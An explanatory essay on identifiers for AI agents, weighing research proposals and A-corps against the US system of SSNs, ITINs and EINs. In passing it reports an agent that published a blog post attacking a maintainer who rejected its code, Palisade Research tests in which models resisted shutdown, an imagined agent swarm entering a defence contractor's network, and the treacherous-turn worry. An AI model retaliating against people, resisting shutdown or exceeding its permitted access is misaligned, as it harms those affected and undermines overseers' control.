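# Separate Identifiers for Different Classes of AI Agent, on the Model of US Taxpayer Numbers

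## What an agent identifier is for

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks, such as filing a form or paying a bill, with limited supervision. An agent identifier is a number or string that singles out one agent in a register. A bank, shop or public office that receives a request from an agent could use the identifier to look up what the agent is and who is responsible for it. Researchers have proposed agent identifiers since at least 2024, but few agents have one, and nobody has settled who should issue them or whether all agents should have the same kind. One possible model is US tax law, under which people, companies and other taxpayers have different kinds of number.

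In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain a Python charting library, rejected a code change from an agent named MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a blog post attacking him. Shambaugh reported in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that nobody had claimed the agent, and complained that harassment by such agents comes with "zero traceability".

Six days after the attack, a person came forward anonymously. Shambaugh passed on their account in a sequel under the same title, which the AI Incident Database (2026) has republished. By this account, the agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for setting up agents, and used models from several companies, so no single company saw everything it did. Shambaugh had to ask the operator to shut it down. He still could not be sure what he had been dealing with. He put the odds at 75% that the agent had written the attack on its own, 20% that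 the operator had directed it, and 5% that a person had been pretending to be an agent.

*AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (Faisal, 2026) describes a phone call to Bouchon Racine, a French restaurant in London. The co-owner, Dave Strauss, thought the caller sounded slightly off and asked whether it was a bot. "Yes this is an AI booking process," it replied. Strauss told it never to call again. The bot did not identify whose agent it was, and the restaurant will find the ban hard to enforce if it cannot recognise the caller next time.

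### The basic terms

The *principal* is the person or organisation an agent acts for, such as the diner who wants a table. The *deployer* is the person or organisation that puts the agent into operation, and may also be its principal. MJ Rathbun's operator was both. A *counterparty* is anyone or anything that deals with the agent from outside, such as Shambaugh, a restaurant, a bank or another agent.

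Counterparties can easily mistake whom an AI agent acts for. Neely (2026), in *The first agent payment was a pizza*, discusses a British trial in which an AI agent took an order for nine small pizzas and requested a bank payment. The agent belonged to the seller, Papa Johns, and shaped the options that the customer saw, but a customer might take such an agent for a personal assistant.

An *instance* is one running copy of an AI system, such as a single chat session. An *identifier* singles out one entity in a *register*, the list in which an issuing body records each identifier and who or what is behind it. Anyone can copy an identifier, so whoever presents one also needs a *credential*, such as a cryptographic key, to prove the right to use it. MJ Rathbun had an identifier of a sort, its account name on the code-sharing site GitHub, but Shambaugh had no register that linked that name to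 a person.

### What a counterparty would use it for

Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, has set out the case for agent identifiers in three co-authored papers. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) notes that someone dealing with an AI system may be unable to find out whether it holds a safety certification, whom to investigate after an incident, or whom to contact to have it shut down if it malfunctions. An identifier helps with all three because it lets people recognise the same system when they encounter it again.

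They compare an agent identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747. People can use it to look up that aircraft's maintenance and incident history, which may differ from that of every other 747. They argue that AI systems need the same precision because two instances of one product can behave quite differently. For example, one user may have given unusual instructions, or an attacker may have taken control of only one session.

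Suppose an agent that gathers shopping and media recommendations for its user malfunctions, flooding discussion forums and overloading websites. Each website can revoke the agent's API token, the code that gives it access to that site. But a token belongs to one service, so the agent can continue on another site, whose operators have no way of knowing what happened on the first. With a common ID, the operators of several sites could report the same agent to its deployer, who could investigate and shut it down. Chan and his co-authors admit that a deployer might ignore the reports, and that nobody knows how much disruption such agents would cause.

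A counterparty about to send sensitive data to someone else's agent may want assurance that the agent has not been compromised by prompt injection, an attack in which planted text overrides the user's instructions. An auditor could check the agent's record of interactions and attach a certificate to its ID. The auditor could also send the certificate directly to the counterparty, but it would still need an identifier to show which agent it covers. The audit would reduce privacy, since the auditor would see everything the agent had said and done.

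The paper's example for investigations is a user who directs an agent to run telephone scams. The agent starts several sub-agents to do parts of the task and spreads them over different deployers. If the telephone company records an ID for every call, and each sub-agent's ID links back to the original agent, police can trace the calls to the user. The gain is modest, because police might reach the same user through network addresses, with help from internet providers. The ID would mainly save time. A scammer could also choose a deployer that issues no IDs, or run the agents at home. The paper's only reply is that the telephone company could refuse a line to any agent without an ID, which would make the service, rather than the agent's owner, responsible for enforcement.

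### From disclosure to a person who answers

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, January 2024) was an early proposal for agent identifiers. It presented them, alongside real-time monitoring and activity logs, as ways for governments and the public to learn where agents operate and who uses them. The weakest form of identifier would disclose only that some agent had taken part in an interaction. A stronger form would point to a particular agent and come with an "agent card", a record that might cover the underlying AI system, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies behind it. A regulator who received complaints about a financial scam could match the identifier in the transaction to a card and ask the deployer to investigate. The paper left open who should see the identifier. In a payment, for example, it could be the bank, the other party, or both.

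*IDs for AI Systems*, which followed later in 2024, assigns identifiers to individual instances of a system. It defines an ID as a container for an identifier and a set of attributes, meaning any information relevant to the instance, such as test results or past incidents. The suggested identifier has two parts, one shared by all instances of a system and one unique to the instance. Chan and colleagues recommended limited experiments rather than using IDs everywhere, especially where agents make large payments or contact people. They thought services should still admit agents without an ID, perhaps with a limit on the number of requests.

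Both papers leave a difficulty with the question of who stands behind the agent. A deployer can number every session it runs without knowing, or telling anyone, who the user is. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, dealt with this in January 2025 by separating three jobs:

- Identity binding links an agent or its actions to an existing legal identity, such as a person or a company. It has two steps: someone authenticates the identity, and someone then links it to the agent.
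- Certification makes claims about an agent's behaviour or properties that others can check, for example which tools it can use or how much autonomy it has.
- An agent ID identifies the instance, and can carry the certificates and the bound identity with it.

Binding an agent to a person or company makes somebody answerable for it. Agents are not legal entities, so a court or a bank needs a person or company to deal with, and the paper suggests that a company run by agents should have at least one human who can answer for each agent. It uses the analogy of a licence plate, which any passer-by can read but only someone with access to the vehicle registry can trace to a name. Similarly, a trusted intermediary could hold the identity of an agent's user and release it only when someone has good reason to ask.

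Separating these jobs is useful because one can fail while another works. For example, certificates may be worthless even where the numbering is sound. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites and often did not perform the checks it advertised. A 2009 analysis found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. In the Rathbun case, an agent ID alone would have let other projects recognise and block the agent, but Shambaugh needed identity binding to find its operator.

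He might not have got it even under Chan's proposals. The proposals use "deployer" in a narrower sense, for an organisation that runs AI systems for users, and rely on these organisations to attach the IDs. MJ Rathbun's operator ran the agent independently and only rented the models. For such agents, *IDs for AI Systems* suggests an automated service that would issue IDs to users on request, much as Let's Encrypt issues security certificates to websites, but it leaves the details to later work. An operator who wanted to stay hidden would request an ID only if GitHub, or another service the agent needed, required one.

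### Where practice stands

Few agents on the market do even the weaker things these papers describe. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Seven published stable identifying text and network addresses that a website can use to check a visitor. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection, which makes them look like human visitors. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website could verify where they came from. That signature identifies the product but does not by itself identify the customer who sent the agent. The index is based on documents rather than tests, so some agents may do more or less than their makers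 have written down.

This makes it hard to say how much agents are already doing. According to Neely, Uber told investors that third-party agents had placed four ride bookings and about 500 food orders in Halloween week of 2026, out of roughly 320 million in total. The market therefore seems tiny, though presumably Uber can count only the agents it recognises.

Records inside organisations are often no better. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of standards and technology, cites a survey by the software company Gravitee in which 21.9% of organisations treated agents as separate identities and 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. When several agents use one key, a log that records only the key cannot show which of them acted. Other agents use a human's login. *Estonia wants to give every AI agent its own ID number*, in The Next Web, reports that an agent today usually has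 to log in as its user, with access to everything the user has, and that Estonia plans to end this by issuing agents separate ID codes.

Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten documents, including technical protocols, an EU regulation and security guidelines, and found that none covers the whole life of an agent's identity. The most mature part of these standards is authentication, in which software proves which system is communicating. The weakest is delegation. If a user authorises an agent, which passes work to a second agent, which passes it to a third, no protocol in use can prove which human authorised the third agent's action.

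The review concludes that nobody can build identity infrastructure for agents by relaxing or extending what exists for humans, which counts against any borrowing from tax law. Much of the evidence for this concerns passwords, fingerprints and browser logins, which presuppose a person who is physically present. A company's tax number does not, so the argument applies less to numbering than to logging in. The review's point about copying is harder to dismiss, because someone can run hundreds of copies of an agent under one credential, and a taxpayer cannot be copied this way.

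### One kind of number or several

Existing proposals mostly assume one kind of identifier for every agent, with differences recorded in the information attached to it. In a typical scheme, published in the AI policy newsletter AI Frontiers, each agent would register through a third party and receive a pseudonymous identifier, again on the model of a licence plate, which the registry could trace to a legally responsible person on request. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four types of identity and warn that confusing them leads to mismatched solutions, but they classify the software into the trained model, the configured agent, the running process, and the authority someone has delegated to it.

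US tax law uses different types of number for different types of holder. The Social Security Administration issues Social Security numbers to eligible individuals. The Internal Revenue Service issues individual taxpayer identification numbers to people who need a tax number but cannot get a Social Security number, and employer identification numbers to companies, trusts, estates and other employers. A similar system for agents might give one type of number to an agent acting for a private person, another to an agent acting for a company, and a third to an agent acting for someone outside the ordinary national register.

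No published proposal appears to model an agent numbering scheme fully on US taxpayer numbers, so whether one would work has to be judged from its design, rule by rule. The simpler alternative is a single series of numbers, with each agent's class listed in its record. Counterparties would then have one register to consult and one format to recognise. Separate kinds of number are worth the added complexity only if the classes need different rules, such as a different issuer or different evidence of who stands behind the agent.

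## How the United States numbers each class of taxpayer

A federal tax regulation determines which kind of number each US taxpayer has; taxpayers do not choose it. The regulation, 26 CFR 301.6109-1, appears as *Identifying numbers* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Its rules form a short decision procedure.

It starts with whether someone needs a number at all. Any US person who files a tax return or similar document must put a number on it. A foreign person has to do so only in certain cases, such as having a US office, earning income from a US business or filing a US return. Someone who does need a number then follows these rules:

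1. An individual uses a Social Security number (SSN).
2. An individual who is not eligible for an SSN uses an individual taxpayer identification number (ITIN).
3. Anyone other than an individual, such as a corporation, partnership, trust or estate, uses an employer identification number (EIN).
4. An individual who employs people, or who runs a business without forming a separate company, may need an EIN as well as a personal number.

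The name "employer identification number" (EIN) is misleading, since even a trust with no employees needs one. A corporation's EIN identifies the taxpayer itself, but the EIN of a sole proprietor (someone in business on their own account) identifies a role. The proprietor uses it for business taxes and an SSN or ITIN for personal taxes. One EIN normally covers all of a sole proprietor's businesses, whereas each corporation in a group of companies must have its own.

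A child whose adoption is pending can have a temporary adoption number. Paid tax preparers have a number for signing other people's returns. A single-owner business that tax law treats as part of its owner generally uses the owner's number.

### Two issuers, three numbers

Between them, the Social Security Administration (SSA) and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issue all three numbers, according to the IRS overview of taxpayer numbers.

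| Number | Issuer | Application form | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSN | SSA | SS-5 | 000-00-0000 |
| ITIN | IRS | W-7 | 900-00-0000 (always starts with 9) |
| EIN | IRS | SS-4 | 00-0000000 |

The SSA keeps a record of each person's earnings, identified by the person's name and SSN, according to the SSA's *Social security numbers*. Although the SSN is not primarily a tax number, Congress made it the default identifier for individuals in tax law, in a provision reproduced in Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018). The IRS therefore depends, for most individuals, on a number that another agency issues under its own rules. Even people who do not want to take part in Social Security must get an SSN if tax law requires them to provide one.

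### What applicants have to prove

The SSA can give an SSN to a US citizen, a permanent resident or another foreigner with permission to work in the country. Under the SSA's *Who can be assigned a social security number* (2003), some people without permission to work can also get one if they need it to receive certain public benefits, but not if they need it only to file a tax return. A foreigner who owes US tax but is not allowed to work there will therefore usually need an ITIN.

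An SSN applicant must provide convincing evidence of age, identity, and citizenship or immigration status. The SSA's *Evidence requirements* also include an in-person interview for first-time applicants aged 12 or over, unless they apply through the immigration system. Parents can request a number when they register a birth, in which case the state sends the child's details to the SSA and the parents don't need to fill in Form SS-5. When someone applies on the form, the SSA searches its files for an earlier number and, if it finds one, issues a replacement card instead of a second number.

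ITIN applicants must prove their identity and their connection to a foreign country. The IRS's *Instructions for Form W-7* (2024) list 13 acceptable kinds of document. A valid passport is enough for most people, and anyone without one needs at least two other documents, such as a national identity card and a foreign driving licence. The IRS accepts only originals or copies certified by the agency that issued them, with a few exceptions for military families. If the SSA has refused the applicant an SSN, the application must also include the refusal letter.

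Applicants for an individual taxpayer identification number (ITIN) must also show that they need the number now, usually by attaching the tax return on which they will use it. The IRS does not issue ITINs just so that people can open a bank account or start a business (*Topic no. 857, Individual taxpayer identification number (ITIN)*).

Applicants for an EIN mostly supply information rather than documents. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form SS-4* (2025), they give the entity's legal name, address and type. They also name a responsible party, the individual who ultimately owns or controls the entity, and normally give that person's SSN or ITIN. A US applicant can apply online and receive an EIN in the same session. During the session, the IRS system checks that the responsible party's name matches the SSN or ITIN and searches for an existing EIN, according to the IRS's *IRM Procedural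 Update* (2025), an amendment to the agency's staff manual.

The IRS can issue EINs this quickly because the SSA or the IRS has usually already checked the identity of the person behind the entity. After one check, a person can get EINs for any number of companies, though the IRS issues no more than one per responsible party per day. The check is only as reliable as the personal number, and some responsible parties do not have one.

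### What the digits show

SSNs and ITINs have the same length and layout, but an ITIN always starts with 9 and an SSN never does. When the SSA changed how it assigns numbers in 2011, it still excluded numbers beginning with 900 to 999, according to *What is Social Security Number (SSN) Randomization?*. An employer can therefore recognise an ITIN without looking it up.

An EIN has only one dash, after the second digit. This is a weaker signal, because some EINs begin with 9, as ITINs do, and can look exactly like an ITIN when typed without the dash.

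Some EINs show more specifically what kind of entity holds them. A 6 or 7 right after the dash is reserved for trusts, estates and nonprofit organisations. IRS staff also give numbers starting with 98 to foreign entities and numbers starting with 66 to businesses in US territories, under the *IRM Procedural Update* (2026). This conflicts with the IRS's statement on a public page that the first two digits now indicate only which office assigned the number.

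The IRS and the SSA both used to put geography into their numbers. The first two digits of an EIN indicated a region until 2001, and the SSA allocated the first three digits of an SSN by state until June 2011. The SSA said it switched to random numbers because they are harder for a fraudster to reconstruct from public information, and because allocating numbers by state had limited how many people in each state could receive one.

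The agencies keep most other facts about a taxpayer in their records. The SSA records whether a foreigner may work and prints any restriction on the card, for example "NOT VALID FOR EMPLOYMENT", but does not encode it in the number. The IRS records whether each number belongs to a US or a foreign person. It assumes that an SSN holder is a citizen or resident, and if the holder proves otherwise, it changes the record but not the number.

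The United States has separate kinds of number for a few broad classes of taxpayer and uses records for details that are more likely to change. An agent scheme could do the same, for example by giving company agents their own kind of number and recording in the register which of them may make payments.

### What the numbers do not confer

An ITIN is for federal tax only. According to the IRS, it does not authorize its holder to work, change their immigration status, qualify them for Social Security benefits or serve as identification outside the tax system. The regulation expressly distinguishes it from an account number for use in employment.

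An ITIN holder also cannot claim the earned income credit, a tax credit for workers on low and moderate incomes. For tax years 2018 through 2025, a child with an ITIN did not count towards the child tax credit. Holders can still qualify for some other benefits, including a credit towards health insurance premiums. The kind of number a person has can therefore determine whether they receive a benefit, even though the number's main purpose is to identify them.

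Someone who has an SSN only to receive a public benefit is still not allowed to work, and if an employer reports earnings under that number, the SSA informs the Department of Homeland Security. An EIN is for business activities and cannot replace the owner's SSN or ITIN. An applicant for an EIN who ticks "corporation" on Form SS-4 is describing the entity, not making a tax election, which is the formal choice of how the IRS will tax it.

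### When a taxpayer changes class

Nobody who has an SSN, or is entitled to one, can get an ITIN. Someone whose SSN application is pending can get an ITIN only if the SSA turns that application down. These rules prevent a person from getting a number from each agency or choosing an ITIN for convenience.

People with an ITIN become eligible for an SSN when they become citizens or permanent residents, or enter the country with permission to work. They must then get an SSN, tell the IRS and use the new number on all future returns. The IRS voids the ITIN and moves the tax history filed under it to the SSN.

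A taxpayer can switch from an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number (ITIN) to a Social Security number (SSN), but not back. An SSN holder who moves abroad and becomes a nonresident for tax purposes keeps the SSN, as does a foreign worker who loses permission to work.

An entity that changes its tax classification, by contrast, keeps its EIN. For example, if the owners of a limited liability company choose to have it taxed as a corporation, the company pays tax under different rules but does not need a new number, according to the IRS's *When to get a new EIN*.

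The two rules differ on whether a taxpayer should keep the same number after a change of class, probably because the numbers record different things. An ITIN implies that its holder cannot get an SSN, which stops being true when the holder becomes eligible for one. An EIN implies only that a particular entity exists, and a new tax election does not change that.

When a person replaces an ITIN with an SSN, their tax records can end up split between the two numbers, because the IRS relies on the holder to report the new SSN. The IRS warns that people who do not report it may not receive credit for all their wages and withheld tax, which could reduce a refund. A company that keeps its EIN when its tax treatment changes avoids this problem, but a bank or supplier that knows only the number cannot tell that the treatment has changed.

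An EIN generally stays with a legal entity for as long as that entity continues. A change of name or address does not affect it, but a sole proprietor who incorporates needs a new EIN, as does a corporation that becomes a partnership or receives a new charter from its state. If two corporations merge and one survives, the survivor keeps its EIN, but if the merger creates a new corporation, that corporation needs its own.

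One exception is a trust that tax law treats as owned entirely by one individual. When that person dies, the trust generally needs a new number even though it continues to exist. Whether an agent needs a new number would likewise be a question when its principal dies or sells it, since the software could keep running unchanged.

### A founder who immigrates

Suppose Ana, a Portuguese citizen living in Lisbon, sets up a corporation in Delaware. She has no US visa, SSN or ITIN. The corporation is not an individual, so it needs an EIN. Ana cannot get an ITIN merely because she is starting a business.

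The IRS lets a person who has neither an SSN nor an ITIN, and is not eligible for one, apply for an EIN for an entity formed in the United States. She completes Form SS-4, names herself as the responsible party, and writes "foreign" in the space for her SSN or ITIN. She cannot apply online, because the online application requires the responsible party to have a number, or through the telephone service for international applicants, because it issues EINs only to entities formed abroad. She can apply by fax, which generally takes four business days, or by post, which takes about four weeks.

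The corporation receives an ordinary EIN rather than one starting with 98, because it was formed in the United States. Ana still has no US number of her own. The corporation's entry in the IRS register leads to her name and address, but not to a personal number backed by an earlier identity check. An agent register that let foreign owners sign up this way would have the same weakness.

The corporation then hires three people in Texas and reports their wages under the EIN it already has. Each employee provides an SSN, since an ITIN is not valid for employment. Ana needs no new number for this, because the corporation is the employer.

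If she had started out as a sole proprietor, she would have been the employer herself and would have needed an EIN for that role. If she already had an ITIN, she would have had to put it on the EIN application, which would have let the IRS connect the two numbers. When she incorporated the business, the new corporation would have needed another EIN.

The following year, the corporation pays Ana a dividend and withholds US tax from it. She believes it withheld too much, so she files a US tax return to claim a refund. She now has a tax reason for an ITIN, so she attaches Form W-7 to the front of the return and encloses her passport. The IRS tells applicants abroad to allow 9 to 11 weeks for processing. She then receives an ITIN of her own, and the corporation keeps its EIN.

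Two years later, Ana moves to the United States as a permanent resident and has to get an SSN. She may be able to request one as part of the immigration process, without filling in Form SS-5. Her Social Security card carries no work restriction. She writes to the IRS, which voids her ITIN and transfers her earlier tax records to the SSN. The corporation must also update its details with the IRS, since its application described her as foreign.

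The corporation keeps its EIN even if Ana later has it taxed as an S corporation, whose profits are generally taxed as its shareholders' income. A bank with both as customers would have to replace only Ana's number in its records. If Ana returned to Lisbon, she would keep her SSN, and the IRS would change only her recorded status.

### The working parts

A similar scheme for AI agents would need a counterpart to each of these parts:

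- **Classes:** a small set of categories, with a rule for deciding which one applies and when someone needs two numbers.
- **Eligibility:** conditions for each kind of number, and the evidence an applicant must provide.
- **Issuer:** a body that assigns the numbers, keeps the register and checks whether an applicant already has one.
- **Responsible person:** a named individual behind each entity. The IRS does not accept a company in this role, except for government bodies.
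- **Duty to ask:** an obligation on those who deal with a taxpayer. Someone who must report another person's number to the IRS but does not know it has to request it, and must sign a statement if the request fails.
- **Upkeep:** rules for keeping the register accurate. An entity has 60 days to report a new responsible party, for example, and an ITIN expires if nobody uses it on a tax return for three consecutive years.

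## What counts as one agent

A taxpayer number works partly because its issuer can count the holders. A person has one body, so the Social Security Administration can check for duplicates. A company has one entry in a state register, created by one filing and ended by another. It remains the same company even if its owners, managers and staff all change.

An AI agent that a user thinks of as one assistant is a combination of a trained model, written instructions, stored memories, tools and an account with a provider. The user or the provider can copy or replace any of these without changing the others. Even a single conversation may run on several chips in different data centres. An agent also has no body and, in most places, no entry in a register. An issuer would therefore have to decide what counts as one agent before assigning any numbers.

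### Copies, mergers and replaced parts

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with an imagined case from 2030. A user lets Claude speed up a slow home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service based on GPT-7 and sends small, cheap Qwen models to test nearby routers, while Amazon's Alexa coordinates. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. The logs show that an agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the routings, but nobody claims it, and the Qwen agents no longer exist.

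The Claude agents in this story might count as eighteen, because each has its own task and memory, or as one, because they began as identical copies working for the same user. The Qwen models might be agents themselves or just parts of the Claude agents. Swarms of this kind already exist. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a single task.

Copying or merging agents can make it unclear which one a number belongs to. Suppose someone copies an assistant and its memories, then uses one copy for travel and the other for household bills. Both have the same past, so there is no more reason to give the original's number to one than to the other. If the owner later combines both sets of memories in one assistant, that assistant has two histories and possibly two numbers. When two corporations merge, they file a document stating which one survives, but nobody files one for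 software.

An agent can also change completely, but gradually. The provider updates the model, the user rewrites the instructions, and new conversations displace old memories until nothing remains of the agent first registered. Arbel and colleagues compare this to the ship of Theseus, the ancient puzzle about a ship whose crew replaces its planks one at a time. Continuity of memory and purpose seems a sensible test of whether it is still the same agent, but the test does not settle how much change makes it a different one.

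A broad legal definition does not settle the count either. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a register of AI systems and define an AI agent to include a copy that an agent makes of itself and a system composed of several agents. Under that definition, a team of twenty agents counts as twenty-one, because the team is also an agent.

### What an investigator would learn from each kind of number

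Suppose a travel company offers its customers an AI assistant built on another firm's model. One customer, Maria, asks her assistant to find a hotel in Porto. It starts three sub-agents, and one of them books forty rooms. The hotel gives an investigator the agent identifier on the booking. How much the identifier helps depends on what the issuer assigned it to.

If the number identifies a model version, the investigator learns which firm trained the model and can look for similar incidents involving the same release. That would help if the model had a defect, but it would not lead to Maria, or even to the travel company, because many businesses use the same model.

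*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, October 2026) is a proposal for agent identity that records a model hash, a short string computed from the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Any change to the weights changes the hash. Two agents started from the same release have the same hash, so the hash can group agents but can't tell them apart. The paper therefore classes it as a "partial identifier" and relies on a separate cryptographic identifier for each agent.

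A recorded hash may also be out of date. If an operator secretly switches to another model, the register still shows the old hash, and outsiders cannot recompute it without access to the weights. Ramil and colleagues suggest watching for changes in behaviour instead. In their example, an agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, and the system raises an alert if that changes by more than 45 milliseconds. It would detect a substitute that responded in 280 milliseconds but not one that responded in 230.

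A number for each deployment, meaning an agent as one company has configured and launched it, would lead the investigator to the travel company. The company could then check the assistant's instructions and tools, and correct them for every customer if they caused the mistake. The investigator would still need the company's logs to find Maria. The issuer would also need a rule for updates, since a company might revise its instructions every week. *TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026), a design for an agent registry, handles updates by giving each agent a lasting identifier and adding a version number to its public address. But it lets an "agent" be either a standalone agent or a whole multi-agent system, so the person registering it still chooses the unit.

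Chan and colleagues proposed assigning an ID to each instance. The investigator could then find the exact session that booked the forty rooms and ask for its messages. An instance ID is the most useful kind for reconstructing events, but it is a poor basis for a ban, because the sub-agent may have run for less than a minute and Maria's next one would have a different ID. The hotel could not connect the two unless a record linked them.

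The remaining option is to give Maria one number for all her agents, as Estonia plans to do with its agent code. The hotel could then bill her, or refuse all her agents at once. But the investigator could not tell from the number whether the booking came from her travel assistant or another of her agents. If an attacker had hijacked one agent with planted text, blocking that agent would also block her others. The number would be even less informative for a company with thousands of agents.

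A single record could hold all four identifiers, and an investigator would want them all for a serious incident. Lawmakers would still have to specify which one a ban, licence or spending limit applies to. In the case of Maria's forty rooms, banning the instance would penalize nobody, while banning the model version would penalize millions of people who had no part in it.

### The individuation problem in *How to Count AIs*

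Philosophers use the term "individuation" for the question of where one thing ends and the next begins. Law professors Arbel and Salib and philosopher Goldstein divide this question in two for legal purposes. "Thin" identity ties each action by an AI to a human principal. "Thick" identity separates AI agents from one another by sorting models, instances and sub-agents into lasting units that each pursue a coherent set of goals.

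Thin identity is the more familiar problem, and they compare it to banks' know-your-customer rules. They think it is not enough, because a principal may be abroad, bankrupt or unable to foresee what an agent will do. If a Walmart employee murders people, the law can punish the employee as well as, or instead of, Walmart. Similarly, they argue, the law should be able to penalize an AI agent directly, for example by taking away money it needs for its task. This requires only that the agent adjust its behaviour in response to penalties, not that it be conscious.

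The sanction has to reach the right agent. The paper illustrates this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. But if each twin is content as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will happily take the punishment while Betty carries on, so the law must treat them as one agent and punish both.

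Two copies of a model are rivals if each has the goal of helping users itself, but not if both have the goal that users get help, whichever copy provides it. In tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, models that already resisted being shut down did so more often when told that no other copy existed. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models behave as though a surviving copy partly makes up for a shutdown. The evidence is slight, since it rests on the effect of one change to a prompt.

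An issuer that numbered agents by their goals would have to guess those goals from an application form. Researchers cannot reliably read a model's goals from its weights, and two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues try to avoid the guesswork with a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". It could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, like an ordinary company, but AIs would run it. The scheme would work as follows:

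1. A human owner registers the A-corp. The register shows who owns it, and a sale takes effect only when someone records it there.
2. The A-corp receives a unique identifier, probably an arbitrary string of letters and digits like a driving licence number, because people confuse company names.
3. The owner gives an AI manager a private cryptographic key, which lets it sign contracts and spend the A-corp's money.
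4. The manager issues limited tokens to other AIs. One instance might be able to inspect network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100.
5. A bank or shop checks the signature on each transaction against a public key in the register, and checks that the token permits the transaction.

US states already give companies entity numbers, but customers rarely see them. An A-corp would present its number in every transaction. The number would identify the entity and its property, no matter how many AIs worked for it or how often they changed.

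A sub-agent would therefore have no legal identity of its own. An A-corp could not escape liability by showing that a sub-agent acted outside its job, as an ordinary employer sometimes can with an employee, because the law would recognise nobody else who could have acted. If a sub-agent with a valid token signed a ruinous contract, the A-corp would legally have signed it. Nobody would need to establish whether it was the same sub-agent that had worked there the day before. Investigators could trace the token to the manager's key and then to the owner.

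The certificate works better for transactions than for accidents. Without it, the A-corp has legally "done nothing". But in the story about the home network, the intruding agent could connect with a router's default password, without a certificate. Arbel and colleagues accept that a market in verified agents would not protect strangers, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle. They want the law to eventually require AIs that take significant public actions to use an A-corp, and to require businesses to check for one. Even then, an agent that broke the rule would leave no signature.

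The A-corp proposal does not count the agents inside each A-corp, but its inventors expect thick identity to emerge anyway. An AI manager needs money and computing power to achieve anything, so it has reason to give broad permissions only to AIs that share its goals. Suppose one instance of Claude, instructed to book a flight to Istanbul, holds the key, and another, instructed to book one to Copenhagen, asks for access. The first might let the second compare taxi fares, and grant it more access only if it proved useful. Managers who judged badly would lose their A-corp's assets, and the A-corp would close. Over time, the surviving A-corps would each behave like a single agent with consistent goals.

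That is a prediction from economic theory, and nobody has run an A-corp to test it. The paper links to an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties, but this tests only one of its premises. Selection would also take time, and people harmed by badly run A-corps in the meantime would have claims against entities with no money left.

### Objections to the A-corp

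One objection is that the proposal treats software as if it had desires and fears. Arbel and colleagues reply that they use words such as "want" only to describe behaviour. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) answers a similar objection to legal agency for AI systems by pointing out that corporations, trusts and states have it without being conscious. Both replies show that an A-corp could exist in law. Whether the threat of losing its assets would change an AI manager's behaviour is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between models.

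Some AI safety researchers worry about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to pursue harmful goals. An A-corp would help such an AI accumulate resources. Defenders of A-corps answer that courts could see and confiscate those resources, that a legal route to wealth would make going rogue less attractive, and that other A-corps would want to protect the legal order they profit from. The first argument depends on courts acting before the AI moves its assets out of their reach.

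Another fear is that successful A-corps would gradually take over much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues respond that the profits of automation might otherwise go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. This assumes that people would keep enough political power to do so, and part of the fear is that they would not.

The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that businesses run by algorithms should be banned because they would be useful mainly for crime. The A-corp is meant to meet this objection by having a known human owner, but the proposal also gives that owner limited liability. If the A-corp caused harm, the owner would normally lose only what they had put into it. Courts could hold the owner liable for more if they had underfunded the A-corp, mixed its money with their own or used it to hide a fraud.

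Limited liability affects the count because it gives owners a reason to create more A-corps. Someone with ten risky agents could put each in its own A-corp, so that a claim against one would not reach the assets of the other nine. The paper predicts in a footnote that the costs of registration and capital will discourage large numbers, and notes that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But if A-corps were cheap, a user could register one for every instance, and the A-corp's number would become an instance number. Few people would register an expensive one for an assistant that books restaurants.

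Blycha and colleagues avoid the question of limited liability for a new entity by registering an AI system as a legal object, tied to one or more identified people or companies. The agent is then something a person owns or answers for, rather than a new legal person. Their register would still need a rule on whether a copy counts as a second object.

### How many numbers there would need to be

The quantity of numbers is not the main difficulty, although numbering every instance could quickly use up a nine-digit series, the length of a Social Security number. If, for illustration, 100 million people each started ten instances a day, those one billion instances would take all one billion combinations in a single day.

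A longer identifier removes the problem. TessIndex assigns each agent a random 96-bit number, written as 20 letters and digits. There are 2^96 such numbers, or about 8 × 10^28. Because the system draws them at random, two agents could receive the same one long before the supply ran out. If n is the quantity already issued and N the total available, the probability of at least one such collision is about

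1 − e^(−n²/2N)

The chance of a collision becomes appreciable only when the count of numbers issued approaches the square root of the count possible, which is 2^48, or about 281 trillion. At that point the chance is 39%. At a billion numbers a day, the system would take about 770 years to get there. After ten years, the chance of any collision would be only about 1 in 12,000. TessIndex also checks each new number against those already issued and draws again if it finds a match.

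An issuer that assigned numbers in sequence would need even less room. A 15-digit series, one digit shorter than most payment card numbers, would last more than 2,700 years at a billion numbers a day.

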